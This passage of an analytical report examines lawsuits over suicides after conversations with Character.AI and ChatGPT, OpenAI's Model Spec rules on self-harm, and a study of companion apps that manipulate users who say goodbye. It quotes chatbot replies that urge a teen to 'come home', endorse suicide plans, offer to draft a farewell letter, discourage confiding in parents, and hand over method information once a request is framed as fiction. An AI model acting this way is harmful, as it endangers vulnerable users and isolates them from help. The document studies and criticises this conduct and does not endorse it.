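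The complaint alleges that in another conversation, the Daenerys character kept returning to the subject of suicide after Sewell had raised it. It asked whether he had a plan, and when he voiced doubts, it answered that they were no reason not to go through with it. A crisis counsellor would also ask about a plan, but to keep him safe. Over-serving poorly explains the reply to his doubts, because he was expressing uncertainty, not asking for encouragement. Engagement interests explain it no better, because a user who dies stops using the product. Of the causes considered so far, a missing or failed safeguard fits best. In a third conversation, from 2023, a chatbot passed over his repeated statements that he wanted to die and turned the exchange sexual, which kept the scene going in a direction he had not asked for.

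On 23 February 2024, after he had trouble at school, his parents took his phone until the end of the school year. In his journal that day, he wrote about how much it hurt to have Dany constantly on his mind, and he tried to reach the app on his mother's Kindle and her work computer. Five days later he found the phone. He promised the character that he would come home to it, and it asked him to do so "as soon as possible". When he asked what it would say if he could come home right now, it told him to. Moments later he fatally injured himself, and he died in hospital about an hour afterwards. According to the complaint, which cites a police report, his last act was logging on to Character.AI.

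In the fiction, a queen is asking an absent lover to return. But Sewell had earlier written of leaving a cruel world and getting back to her, so by February "home" could stand for death, and an attentive person who had read everything would have seen the danger. The transcript can't show whether the model still had that earlier passage in its context. The final reply followed his fiction, granted his expressed wish and brought the company no further use, which favours the over-serving reading. However, the character had also pressed him to hurry, which he had not requested.

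### Juliana Peralta

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Thornton, Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023, less than four months before Sewell died. Her parents sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in September 2025. Their complaint centres on a character she had confided in for months, called Hero and based on one in the video game *Omori*.

Juliana's parents allege that when she said friends were slow to answer her messages, the character Hero sympathised and thanked her for always making time for it. When she spoke of suicide, it told her not to think that way and said they would work through it together. Her parents allege that the app never directed her to help or alerted anyone, and that other characters drew her into sexual conversations.

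Hero's replies don't fit the over-serving reading well, because the character resisted what the user said she was thinking of doing. It behaved like the loyal friend she had chosen, but it also offered itself as the remedy and turned a complaint about her friends into praise for spending time with a chatbot. She hadn't asked for either. Nepal and colleagues found the same pattern in chatbots that soon stopped recommending outside help, and it is just as ambiguous here.

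### What Character.AI and Google argued

Character Technologies' main defence was that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all of Garcia's claims. It argued that its characters' words are speech that users have a right to receive, and compared talking to them with talking to computer-controlled characters in a video game. It also argued that the app is a service, not a product, and that it had no special relationship with Sewell that would create a legal duty to him. In its free-speech argument, the company presents the conversations as something users seek out. This overlaps with the over-serving reading's account of what happened, but the company denies that anyone was at fault.

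In October 2024 Jerry Ruoti, Character.AI's head of trust and safety, told CBS News that an internal investigation had found that Sewell rewrote some of the character's replies to make them sexually explicit, and that he, not the character, had written the most graphic ones. If Ruoti was right, Sewell wanted and wrote some of the worst passages himself. The complaint acknowledges that some replies in his chats are labeled "edited", but says his family cannot tell whether the originals were more or less harmful and that the company should have the records to show which.

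Ruoti's claim concerns the sexual passages and doesn't explain the last exchange or the demand for loyalty. It was also an unsworn statement by a defendant about records that only the defendant held. Even if the claim is true, a model that continues from an explicit line written by a 14-year-old is still following a child's wishes too faithfully.

Google denied making or distributing the app. It described itself as an investor and a supplier of cloud computing, and argued that Garcia had identified no Google component in the product. It also denied knowing of any wrongdoing by Character Technologies.

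In a public statement quoted by the Free Speech Center, the developer said it wanted to provide "a space that is engaging and safe". This is weak evidence that the chatbot served the developer's interest in engagement, since "engaging" can just mean interesting.

### The May 2025 order

Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She ruled that Character Technologies could assert its users' First Amendment rights, but that it had not explained why words strung together by a language model count as speech. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company that hands decisions to an AI tool is still making an expressive choice. Conway concluded only that she was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech at that stage. The American free-speech group FIRE calls her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The order left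 the matter open, so the company could have raised the defence again with more evidence.

Conway's ruling on product liability bears more directly on the two readings. American courts don't usually treat ideas or words, such as the contents of a novel, as products. She held that Character.AI is a product for those of Garcia's claims that arise from defects in the app, but not for those that arise from "ideas or expressions within the app". Her examples of alleged design choices were the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of reporting tools, the characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of such defects.

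That distinction gives plaintiffs a reason to describe a harmful reply as the result of a design, and the engagement reading is about design. But only the human mannerisms on Conway's list have much to do with holding users' attention. Missing age checks and reporting tools would be defects even if the app's makers had no interest in how long anyone stayed. Conway also didn't say how to classify a character's plea to come home, which is both expression and a product of the design.

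Conway made several other rulings, none of them findings of fact. She ruled that the company could owe Sewell a duty because, on Garcia's account, releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. She allowed the claims that Google had supplied a component and aided Character Technologies' wrongdoing. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct was aimed at Sewell, whose mother had not witnessed it. She also required the founders to wait 90 days before again disputing the court's jurisdiction over them.

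### The January 2026 settlements

Court filings in January 2026 showed that Character Technologies, its founders and Google had agreed to settle Garcia's suit in Florida and four others from Colorado, New York and Texas, including the Peralta family's. Legal Newsline reported that the parties released few details of Garcia's settlement and that Conway's order of 7 January confirmed the dismissal.

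The parties did not disclose the terms, and the filings contained no admission of liability. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because it wants to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, so an undisclosed payment supports neither reading. After the agreements, the families could no longer use those suits to obtain internal documents or test Ruoti's claim about the edits.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

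Without those documents, the best independent evidence about Character.AI comes from the farewell study by De Freitas and colleagues. The rate of manipulative replies varied widely between apps. The headline figure of 37% is an average of five apps and excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, which produced no manipulative replies. Across all six apps, 374 of 1,200 replies (31%) were manipulative.

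| App | Manipulative replies to 200 farewells | Carried advertising | Sold paid extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 (59%) | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 114 (57%) | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 62 (31%) | No | Yes |
| Character.AI | 53 (26.5%) | No | Yes |
| Chai | 27 (13.5%) | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0 | No | No |

The researchers argue that an app's purpose shapes its behavior, and they cite the contrast with Flourish as support. That is plausible, but it rests on a single app, which differs from the rest in more than its business model. Flourish presents itself as a wellness buddy, and users wouldn't expect a wellness buddy to plead with them like a romantic partner. Nor is there a simple link to revenue, because Chai carried advertising and still had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps. On Character.AI, the team chose popular characters at random. If users prefer needy characters,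 such a sample would contain more of them even if the company had never asked for neediness.

In the first experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot the team had built, said goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or a manipulative one. Those who received the neutral farewell stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. Those who received a hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The multiples the study reports are large partly because people in the neutral group did so little.

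The tactic closest to the Daenerys character's pleas had the weakest effect. The companion told participants that it existed solely for them and begged them not to leave, and they stayed for only 42 seconds. The team also read 250 conversations in which people replied to a manipulative farewell, and about three quarters of those people repeated that they wanted to go. In a later experiment, the tactics that extended use also made people more inclined to abandon the app, especially when the language was needy or coercive. A company that measured use only in the minutes after a goodbye would see a gain, even though use might fall over several months.

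These participants were paid adults with an average age of 42, talking once to a stranger. Guilt played no detectable part in keeping them in the conversation, as the researchers had expected, because guilt usually depends on a close relationship. Sewell had been talking to the same character for months and believed it suffered when he was away. The experiment may therefore understate the effect of a plea on someone like him, but it can't show by how much.

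### Whether companionship can be separated from holding the user

The audit suggests that an app can offer companionship without manipulating users who try to leave. The coders found no manipulation in 147 of Character.AI's 200 replies, so characters could often let users go while staying in the story. For example, a character can say it looks forward to talking tomorrow without claiming that it will suffer in the meantime. Companionship also doesn't require asking a user to ignore other people. A developer could train a model not to do this, though it would limit how some characters, such as jealous queens, could be played.

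Over-serving the user is harder to distinguish from serving engagement when a user in real danger is role-playing with a chatbot. The safe response may be for the chatbot to stop playing Daenerys, speak plainly and involve another person. That would break the immersion that the user came for and that brings them back. An app that stays in character could be over-serving the user and protecting engagement at once, and the reply would look the same. Character.AI later barred minors from open-ended chat, which avoided the problem for that group by withdrawing the service.

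A flat subscription makes it easier for a company to let users log off, since an extra hour brings in no extra fee. But the subscription lasts only as long as the person wants the character. There is nothing sinister in hoping that people renew a subscription they enjoy. Some companion users, though, stay because they are lonely, and they may cancel if the company helps them find friends. To show that it was serving those users and not holding them, Character Technologies would need evidence that it counted such cancellations as successes.

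## What ChatGPT said to users who died, and OpenAI's defence

ChatGPT plays no character unless a user asks for one, so people mostly write to it as themselves. This makes their expressed wishes easier to identify than on Character.AI. The longest public set of quotations comes from Adam Raine's case. The *First Amended Complaint* reproduces exchanges from the seven months before he died on 11 April 2025. These are still allegations, but OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) describes the excerpts in the family's original complaint as "selective portions of his chats that require more context". So the company seems to accept that they are genuine, while disputing what they show.

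Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for geometry, chemistry and Spanish. Late that autumn he told it he felt lonely and numb, and in December he wrote that he found it calming to know he could end his life. ChatGPT replied that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an "escape hatch". By 10 March he was describing preparations for suicide, and between 22 March and 4 April he told it of four attempts. The quoted replies from these months include help he asked for, help and validation he did not ask for, advice that went against his wish to be noticed, and referrals to outside help.

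### Help he asked for

On 21 March Adam asked ChatGPT about suicide methods, and it answered. When he asked a more specific question, it resisted and gave him crisis resources. After he wrote that he was building a character, ChatGPT thanked him for clarifying and gave him the information. His parents allege that he acted on it within hours, in the first of the four attempts.

ChatGPT followed his expressed wish at the expense of his welfare. It could have refused to give him the information and still kept him talking by offering to discuss how he felt, so the exchange favours the over-serving reading. It is less clear whether ChatGPT gave way because he insisted or because its safeguards had weakened. One sentence changed its answer, which suggests a readiness to comply. But that sentence came after months of conversation, and OpenAI admits that its safeguards can degrade in long exchanges.

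Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025), citing the New York Times, reported that Adam got past the safeguards by telling ChatGPT he was writing a story. According to the complaint, ChatGPT had suggested the idea. It told him that if he was asking "from a writing or world-building angle", it could help make the details accurate, and that if he had personal reasons, it was there for that too. The family's lawyers argue that this taught him how to get round the safeguards, and they partly blame OpenAI's written rule that the model should assume good intentions. A model might well make such a suggestion if it was trained to look for an acceptable way to grant each request, or if it was trained to avoid ending conversations.

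### Help and validation he did not ask for

Early on 10 April, Adam wrote that he didn't want his parents to think they had done something wrong. ChatGPT replied that they would carry the weight for the rest of their lives, but that this didn't mean he owed them survival. Without being asked, it then offered to help him write them a letter.

ChatGPT's offer to draft a farewell letter resembles what it did in harmless conversations. The complaint says it drew Adam in from the start with praise for his curiosity and offers to continue. A student who mentions an essay often welcomes an offer to draft it, so a model can learn to predict the next request and offer to fulfil it. If that happened here, ChatGPT over-served Adam in a looser sense, by acting on a wish it had inferred. The engagement reading explains why ChatGPT would propose another task, but it less easily explains why that task would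 be a farewell letter from a regular user, whose death would end his engagement.

Neither reading explains the remark about survival well. Adam's worry about his parents was a possible reason to stay alive, and ChatGPT argued against it although he had not asked it to. Like the Daenerys character's answer to Sewell Setzer's doubts, this reply is easier to explain as a failure of safeguards.

Three days earlier, Adam had said he might wait until the first day of school and "see if anything changes" before ending his life. ChatGPT told him that this made complete sense, and wrote about his death as if it were already settled. His message contained both a plan and some hope, and ChatGPT endorsed the plan. Such sycophancy is expected under both readings, so telling them apart requires evidence of why the model had learned to agree so readily.

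### Replies against his wish to be noticed

On 24 March, after his second attempt, Adam leaned towards his mother so that she would see an injury, then told ChatGPT that she had said nothing. ChatGPT replied that this must feel like confirmation of his worst fears and added, "You're not invisible to me." Three days later, he described a difficult talk with her about his mental health, and ChatGPT told him it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her for now. Within minutes, he wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plans where someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to and wrote, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

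Adam had said plainly that he wanted someone to intervene. ChatGPT opposed that wish, acted against his welfare and kept his secret inside the conversation. Together, these favour the engagement reading. In another exchange, Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother. ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only the version of Adam he was allowed to see, whereas it had "seen it all". The over-serving reading can't easily explain this reply, because Adam had just said he was close to his brother.

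ChatGPT pleaded with Adam not to leave the evidence out, then proposed making their conversation the first place where someone saw him. The complaint omits some of what ChatGPT said in between. The missing words might have given a safety reason, since counsellors also want dangerous things out of a suicidal person's reach. But a counsellor would have tried to involve a parent. The closest ChatGPT came was offering to help Adam think through who might be safest to talk to, and it then offered the alternative of keeping things "just us".

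The advice about his mother is harder to classify, because the complaint summarises what Adam told ChatGPT about his talk with her instead of quoting it. ChatGPT was agreeing with him if he had written that he regretted confiding in her, but discouraging him if he had written that he wanted to try again.

### Referrals to help

The complaint acknowledges that ChatGPT often pointed Adam towards help. When he wrote that he would kill himself that night, it responded, in the lawyers' paraphrase, with gentle suggestions to reach out. After the third attempt, it warned him of the danger he was in and suggested medical attention. A New York Times report syndicated in the Oman Observer says his father saw helpline messages "again and again" when he read the chat, particularly where Adam had sought specific information. ChatGPT also gave him some direct support, telling him on 10 March that the part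 of him that hesitated was "worth listening to".

These replies served Adam's welfare, and we would not expect them on either reading. However, a referral does little good if the chatbot drops it when the user objects. Many of the chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested gave way after a refusal, and so did ChatGPT on 4 April. Adam sent photographs of a fresh injury, and ChatGPT gave first-aid advice. He told it to shut up and said the injury was minor, so it turned to discussing his depression. When he then asked whether someone should check the injury, ChatGPT suggested medical attention and told him, "I'm here with you."

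### The last exchange

In the early hours of 11 April, Adam sent ChatGPT a photograph of his preparations and asked whether they were good. ChatGPT approved of them and offered to help improve them. When he asked whether they could be fatal, it gave a technical assessment and added, "Whatever's behind the curiosity, we can talk about it. No judgment." After he made his purpose plain, ChatGPT replied that it knew what he was asking and would not look away. It confirmed the information about the method, said it was not there to offer "therapy buzzwords", and told him that he wanted to die because he was tired of being strong, not because he was weak. His mother found him a few hours later.

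ChatGPT's words to Adam fit both readings. In the over-serving reading, it gave a practical answer to a practical question and spared him the kind of safety talk he had brushed aside a week earlier. The engagement reading is that it presented itself as a companion who would face what other people had missed, and invited him to keep talking to it. That invitation is weak evidence of a commercial motive, because a crisis counsellor would also have encouraged him to talk. The technical answer did nothing to keep him using ChatGPT, although a model trained to agree for the sake of retention might still have given it.

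ChatGPT also mentioned that Adam had previously chosen 1 August as the date of his death, so it may have treated the danger as months away when it was minutes away. Such a mistake could happen without any motive, but it would not excuse the technical help, which was unsafe whatever the date.

### What the word counts can show

According to the complaint, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, about six times as often. These counts can't establish that ChatGPT was pushing the subject on him, although Orlins's headline, *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, suggests it. ChatGPT writes more than its users do. In the exchange about the letter, Adam's message was 29 words long and the quoted part of the reply was about 125. A fair comparison would use mentions per thousand words and include who first raised the subject in each conversation.

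ChatGPT's total also includes warnings, because a referral that names the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, the American crisis line, counts as a mention. Storyboard18, relaying a Washington Post report, says there were 74 hotline alerts between December and April. If each named the line once, they would account for only about 6% of the 1,275 mentions. But a word count would also miss the quoted reply about the letter, one of the most harmful in the complaint, because it doesn't contain the word "suicide".

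ChatGPT discussed suicide with a 16-year-old hundreds of times, too often for occasional slips to explain, so OpenAI had no working block on the topic. But we can't tell from the count whether ChatGPT was encouraging him, informing him or trying to dissuade him, because a clinician who talked with him over the same months might also have used the word "suicide" often.

The two sides also count referrals differently. OpenAI counts more than 100, including suggestions to contact trusted people as well as crisis resources, and *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* reports that this count covers roughly nine months of use. The family's lawyers count 74, but they include only hotline alerts over about five months, so both figures could be correct.

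### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer to the Raine family's complaint on 25 November 2025. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) quotes its claim that Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people with "cries for help, which he said were ignored". OpenAI also says that he had shown significant risk factors for self-harm for several years before he used ChatGPT. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI argues that his full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that, according to the filing, Adam said his suicidal thoughts had begun at age 11 and blamed a change in his medication for worsening his depression.

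OpenAI also relies on its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or bypassing its protective measures, and require users under 18 to have a parent's consent. In its answer to the lawsuit, the company attributes the harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". "Unforeseeable" is the weakest item on this list, because a company that bans a use in its terms has presumably foreseen it. But lawyers often plead several alternatives in case one fails, so the weakness of this one doesn't undermine the others.

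The two sides agree about many of the facts but dispute who was responsible. The complaint quotes Adam as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11. It also includes referrals, his claim to be building a character, and the message in which, impatient with safety advice, he told ChatGPT to shut up. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called OpenAI's answer "disturbing" and said the company was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

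According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI argues that Adam repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings. On that account, the system sometimes gave in to a persistent user, which is close to the over-serving reading except that OpenAI blames the user. The terms of use may matter to a jury dividing responsibility, but they don't explain why the model produced its replies. If a teenager can remove a safeguard by mentioning a fictional character, the model complies too readily, whatever terms he accepted.

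OpenAI's defence covers only the replies that Adam pressed for. He didn't press ChatGPT to offer to write a farewell letter, and no misuse on his part explains its advice to keep his pain from his mother. OpenAI also says that people ignored his cries for help, presumably to show that others had failed him, but this makes the advice look worse. If Adam was repeatedly trying to get people's attention, ChatGPT went against something he had wanted for weeks when it pleaded with him to hide the evidence. That is a reason to doubt that over-serving explains the whole conversation.

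### The other deaths

The public evidence about the other users is thinner, and most of it is lawyers' summaries. Tech Justice Law, which represents Zane Shamblin's parents, says ChatGPT encouraged the 23-year-old and then gave him detailed instructions until the moment he died. His parents are the first to accuse OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of manslaughter. All Global News' *ChatGPT and Suicide* (2025), a rewrite of another outlet's report, says that when Shamblin considered putting off his death to attend his brother's graduation, ChatGPT told him that missing it would not be a failure.

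Shamblin had expressed both a wish to die and a wish to wait, and ChatGPT made it easier for him to act on the wish to die. Encouraging him to wait would have been better for his welfare. It would also have kept him as a user for longer, so a reply aimed only at prolonging use should have treated the graduation as a reason to wait. ChatGPT's reply therefore counts against the simplest version of the engagement reading. It fits over-serving only if he had expressed the wish to die more strongly, and judging that requires the rest of the conversation.

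Joshua Enneking's mother, Karen, alleges that he spent months talking to ChatGPT before he died. Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* says ChatGPT's responses manipulated him and ultimately coached him through a suicide plan. "Coached" could mean that ChatGPT over-served him by helping with a plan he brought to it, or that it introduced parts of the plan itself, which would make the manipulation claim stronger.

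According to the suit over his death, 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey began using ChatGPT for help. Fortune reports the allegation that it instead caused addiction and depression, and eventually gave him information on suicide methods. His original request doesn't fit over-serving, because he asked for help and allegedly became addicted instead. The later information may fit, if he requested it. The alleged addiction is consistent with the engagement reading, but it is an effect on Lacey and doesn't establish the company's purpose. Orlins's account doesn't give enough detail to classify Joseph Ceccanti's conversations, because it lists his name but quotes nothing he or ChatGPT wrote.

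Stephanie Gray sued over the death of her son, Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado who died in November 2025. The ChatGPT messages quoted in CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* describe the end of life as peaceful. Gray alleges that ChatGPT turned her son's favourite childhood picture book, *Goodnight Moon*, into a "suicide lullaby". Whether that was over-serving or unrequested encouragement depends on whether Gordon asked for the rewrite or ChatGPT proposed it. OpenAI called the death "very tragic" and said it was reviewing the filings.

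The dispute over who raised the subject is sharpest in the case of Mathias Habib, who died in April 2026. Tech Justice Law says ChatGPT drew the 15-year-old "unprompted" into discussions of philosophy that persuaded him to see life as suffering and death as freedom. But LBCI reports that, by his family's account, he started the conversation in January, when he had decided to read Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations* and asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult. The alleged steering towards nihilism happened over the next three months. At about 2:10 a.m. on 30 March, he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, and he died 23 days later.

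"Unprompted" may mean only that Mathias did not ask for the darker ideas. Even that is hard to judge from a summary, because Stoic writers discuss when a person may choose to die, and a faithful explanation of their books could raise the subject without any steering. If the logs show that ChatGPT kept turning from his questions to the worthlessness of life, the over-serving reading would explain little of what happened before 30 March. The engagement reading would still need evidence beyond the steering. His father describes "a few conversations" over three months, which is not obviously heavy use, although the police reportedly described his exposure as prolonged. If Mathias asked for the help that ChatGPT allegedly gave with a post to appear after his death, that help would fit over-serving best.

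### Who chose the excerpts

Plaintiffs' lawyers chose almost every exchange in this section to help win their cases. A selected quotation can prove that ChatGPT wrote a particular sentence, but not how typical that sentence was. Often it also leaves out what the user had written just before, which readers need to know to tell over-serving from steering. According to Adam's complaint, 67% of his conversations included mental health themes, so about a third did not.

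The lawyers' editing is visible within the complaint. Where ChatGPT at first refused to give Adam method information, the complaint replaces the refusal with a short note in brackets, then quotes at length the harmful answer that followed. Its opening summary ends one of ChatGPT's technical statements with a full stop, but a fuller quotation later in the document continues with a qualification. The summary also places ChatGPT's offer to improve Adam's preparations after he asked whether they could be fatal, while the fuller version places it before. The summary dates the letter offer to five days before his death, and the later account dates it to the day before. These differences don't make the replies safe, but the order matters because offering to improve something is worse after the user has asked whether it can kill.

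OpenAI has its own reasons for choosing what to disclose. It submitted the chat transcripts to the court under seal, citing the sensitivity of the material, so when it filed its answer, reporters could read its claim of more than 100 referrals but could not check their wording or what followed them. Currier (2025) quotes the Washington Post as saying in late December that the full conversations in these cases were not public. The Post's reporting on Adam used an analysis of his account that his family's lawyers had supplied. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asked people to reserve judgment because the first filings often leave out important circumstances. That is fair advice about the complaints, and it applies equally to OpenAI's answer.

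The cases are also a biased sample, because families sue after the worst outcomes, and someone whom ChatGPT talked out of suicide has nothing to sue over. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. With the 900 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in February 2026, that would be about 1.35 million people. A few dozen lawsuits can't show how many of them received replies like those Adam received, or how many received good ones.

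NPR's story also shows how a more complete record can reach outsiders. Sophie Rottenberg talked to ChatGPT about her distress for months before her death. Her best friend later found the conversations on her laptop, and her mother, Laura Reiley, shared the whole log of nearly 1,800 pages with NPR. Reiley still decided who could see it, but journalists with the full log can read any passage in context and count the good replies as well as the bad ones.

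The Raine transcripts may become available too. In an update of 17 December 2025, OpenAI said the family had chosen to keep only a select portion under seal, and that the company would follow the court's decision on what to make public. If the court releases most of the log, people with no stake in the case could count how often ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in someone and how often it urged him to.

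## OpenAI's written rules for conversations about suicide

The Raine family's claim of intentional misconduct relies heavily on the rules for ChatGPT's conduct that OpenAI has published since May 2024. The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI rewrote these rules to keep people in crisis talking. The texts support part of that account. OpenAI did instruct its model to stay in conversations about suicide, but it kept its ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm in both revisions the lawyers complain about.

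### How the lawyers infer a motive

The *First Amended Complaint* alleges that in 2022 OpenAI programmed the first ChatGPT to refuse outright to answer questions about self-harm, with replies such as "I can't answer that", and later came to see these refusals as interruptions that weakened users' dependence and shortened their time on the platform. On 8 May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, the company allegedly replaced the refusal with an instruction that ChatGPT should let users feel heard and never leave the conversation. On 12 February 2025, it allegedly weakened the rules again by removing suicide and self-harm from its "disallowed content" and asking only for extra care. Adam's use then rose steeply, and he died two months after the February change.

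Readers can check the 2024 and 2025 steps against the published rules, but not the lawyers' claim about what OpenAI thought of refusals, which matters most for intent. In the passage that makes this claim, the lawyers quote no email, memo or witness. They infer the motive from the order of events and from who stood to gain.

OpenAI also disputes when the change began. In *Helping people when they need it most*, published on the day the Raines sued, the company says it has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and to shift into supportive, empathic language. If so, the change of tone came more than a year before GPT-4o. The statement is unsworn and serves OpenAI's interests, but conversations saved from 2023 could test it. If ChatGPT was still giving one-line refusals in early 2024, the family's chronology would look much stronger.

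The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, also accuse OpenAI of deliberately removing safety measures to maximise engagement, according to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026). Nelson died in May 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly gave him advice about drugs.

### What each version prohibited

OpenAI published the first draft of its *Model Spec* on 8 May 2024. It contained objectives (broad aims, such as helping the user), rules and defaults. Users and developers (here, the businesses that build on OpenAI's models) could override defaults but not rules. One rule was that the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm". The passage the lawyers object to was a default, under which the model should give users a space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, provide crisis resources where applicable, and not change or quit the conversation.

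The complaint quotes the beginning and end of that guidance and leaves out the support and crisis resources in between. It also alleges that OpenAI banned encouragement of self-harm "only after" telling the model to stay in the conversation. In the document, the ban comes before the default instruction to stay and has more authority, and that instruction refers the reader back to the ban.

GPT-4o could not have learned its launch behaviour from the finished draft, so the five-day gap proves little, even though it looks damning in the complaint. OpenAI wrote that it had not yet used the document in its current form, although parts of it came from guidance already used in training. That older guidance may have shaped GPT-4o, and later versions of the model may have learned from the draft itself.

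The family next attacks the 12 February version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). As the complaint alleges, OpenAI placed self-harm under a heading about taking extra care in risky situations. But under that heading it repeated the ban in the same words and gave it the highest level of authority. In the accompanying example, a user asks for information about methods. In the acceptable reply, the assistant declines, gives a crisis line and offers to keep listening, while in the unacceptable one it starts to list methods. A separate rule, which OpenAI kept within disallowed content, forbids detailed steps for activities that could harm people, whatever the context. On an ordinary reading, that rule also covers information about suicide methods.

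The complaint says that OpenAI prohibited "engagement" on these topics before the February 2025 revision. But it also says that in May 2024 OpenAI had already replaced refusal with an order to keep talking, which contradicts the first claim. OpenAI had no published ban on discussing suicide by February 2025, so the revision could not have removed one.

The February 2025 text was stricter about requests to edit or analyse text that a user supplied. Under the 2024 draft, the model was never to refuse such requests, regardless of the other rules. Read literally, this covered someone who pasted in a farewell letter and asked for edits. OpenAI narrowed the exception in February so that it no longer overrode the self-harm ban. But OpenAI also moved in the direction the family objects to, by changing "should not" to "should never" in the rule against changing or quitting the conversation.

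OpenAI has revised the document several times since Adam's death. The later rows below draw on OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), which summarise the main changes.

| Version | Rule on self-harm | Guidance on the conversation itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 guidelines (as the Raines allege) | Refuse outright when asked about self-harm | None alleged |
| 8 May 2024 | Must not encourage or enable it; users cannot override this | Should not change or quit the conversation; users can override this |
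| 12 February 2025 | Same ban, plus duties to convey that help exists and to advise immediate help when danger is imminent | Should never change or quit the conversation; users can override this |
| 27 October 2025 | Section extended to signs of delusions and mania | New top-level section against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance |
| 18 December 2025 | For ages 13 to 17, refuse to take part in self-harm or in concealing harm | For ages 13 to 17, encourage the involvement of parents and other trusted adults |
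| 18 August 2026 | No change listed | Clearer principles on how the model should relate to teenagers |

The October 2025 section on isolation covers the replies that are hardest to explain as over-serving, such as ChatGPT's advice that Adam avoid opening up to his mother. In it, OpenAI recognised that a model can harm people by drawing them away from others as well as by granting their requests. A company can add such a rule after discovering a fault it never intended, so the addition doesn't show why the earlier model behaved as it did.

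### Which rules a user could override

The version of OpenAI's rules in force during Adam's last two months ranked instructions at four levels: Platform, Developer, User and Guideline. Only OpenAI can set Platform rules. Developers can override Developer-level rules, and users can override User-level rules by saying so explicitly. Even hints from context can override a Guideline. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted swearing. In September 2025 OpenAI renamed the top level "Root".

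Suppose a user writes, "Stop mentioning helplines and give me method information." Under OpenAI's procedure, the model first gathers every instruction that might apply and assigns each the level of its source. It then discards any instruction that conflicts with a higher-level one or that a later instruction at the same level has replaced. The request for method information conflicts with a Platform rule, so the model should decline it. The user can switch off the gentle encouragement to seek further support because it is only a User-level default. But the Platform rule still applies, so the model should tell the user that they are not alone and that people and resources can help, and advise them to get immediate help if the danger is imminent.

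A user in crisis can therefore weaken the model's encouragement to seek help by objecting to it, but can't remove it. That fits the over-serving reading and resembles what happened on 4 April, when Adam dismissed safety advice and ChatGPT changed its approach. OpenAI said it wanted to empower users and avoid being paternalistic, so it put as many instructions as possible at the lowest level. It allowed the model to push back when a request was against the user's interests, but the model was to remain "respectful of the user's final decisions", which is dangerous when a user is deciding whether to live.

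The ranking also weakens the complaint's claim that OpenAI gave its model an "unresolvable contradiction" by telling it both to keep talking about self-harm and to avoid reinforcing it. A model can decline to give method information and still listen, as OpenAI's example shows. If the two aims did conflict, the ban would take priority. The family's better argument is that, in practice, a model trained to be warm, patient and non-judgmental for months on end may become worse at saying no, even if the written rules are consistent.

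Another Platform rule is relevant to Adam's claim that he was building a character. The model should assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous and has a reasonable innocent meaning. Adam's request was hardly ambiguous after months of talk about suicide, and OpenAI also told the model to consider a user's history where it was available. But OpenAI warns in the same document that ChatGPT may cut a very long conversation down to its newest and most relevant parts. The model could have applied the rule reasonably to the text it had and still misjudged him completely.

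In its discussion of this rule, OpenAI accepted that its model would sometimes give information under one framing that it would refuse under another. Its example is a shopkeeper asking about shoplifting methods to prevent theft. OpenAI called the problem "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior", and nine months later, in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, it blamed Adam's misuse. The earlier passage helps OpenAI by showing that it didn't invent this position for the case. But OpenAI can't easily argue that it couldn't foresee someone disguising a request, because it had already published an example of the problem.

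### The risk OpenAI described in advance

A passage in the February 2025 text is even more awkward for the defence. OpenAI listed three broad ways its models could do harm: pursuing the wrong goal, making a mistake in a task, and obeying a harmful instruction. On the third, it wrote that the model "might cause harm by simply following user or developer instructions", and its first example was providing self-harm instructions. It said that in such cases empowering the user conflicts directly with preventing harm.

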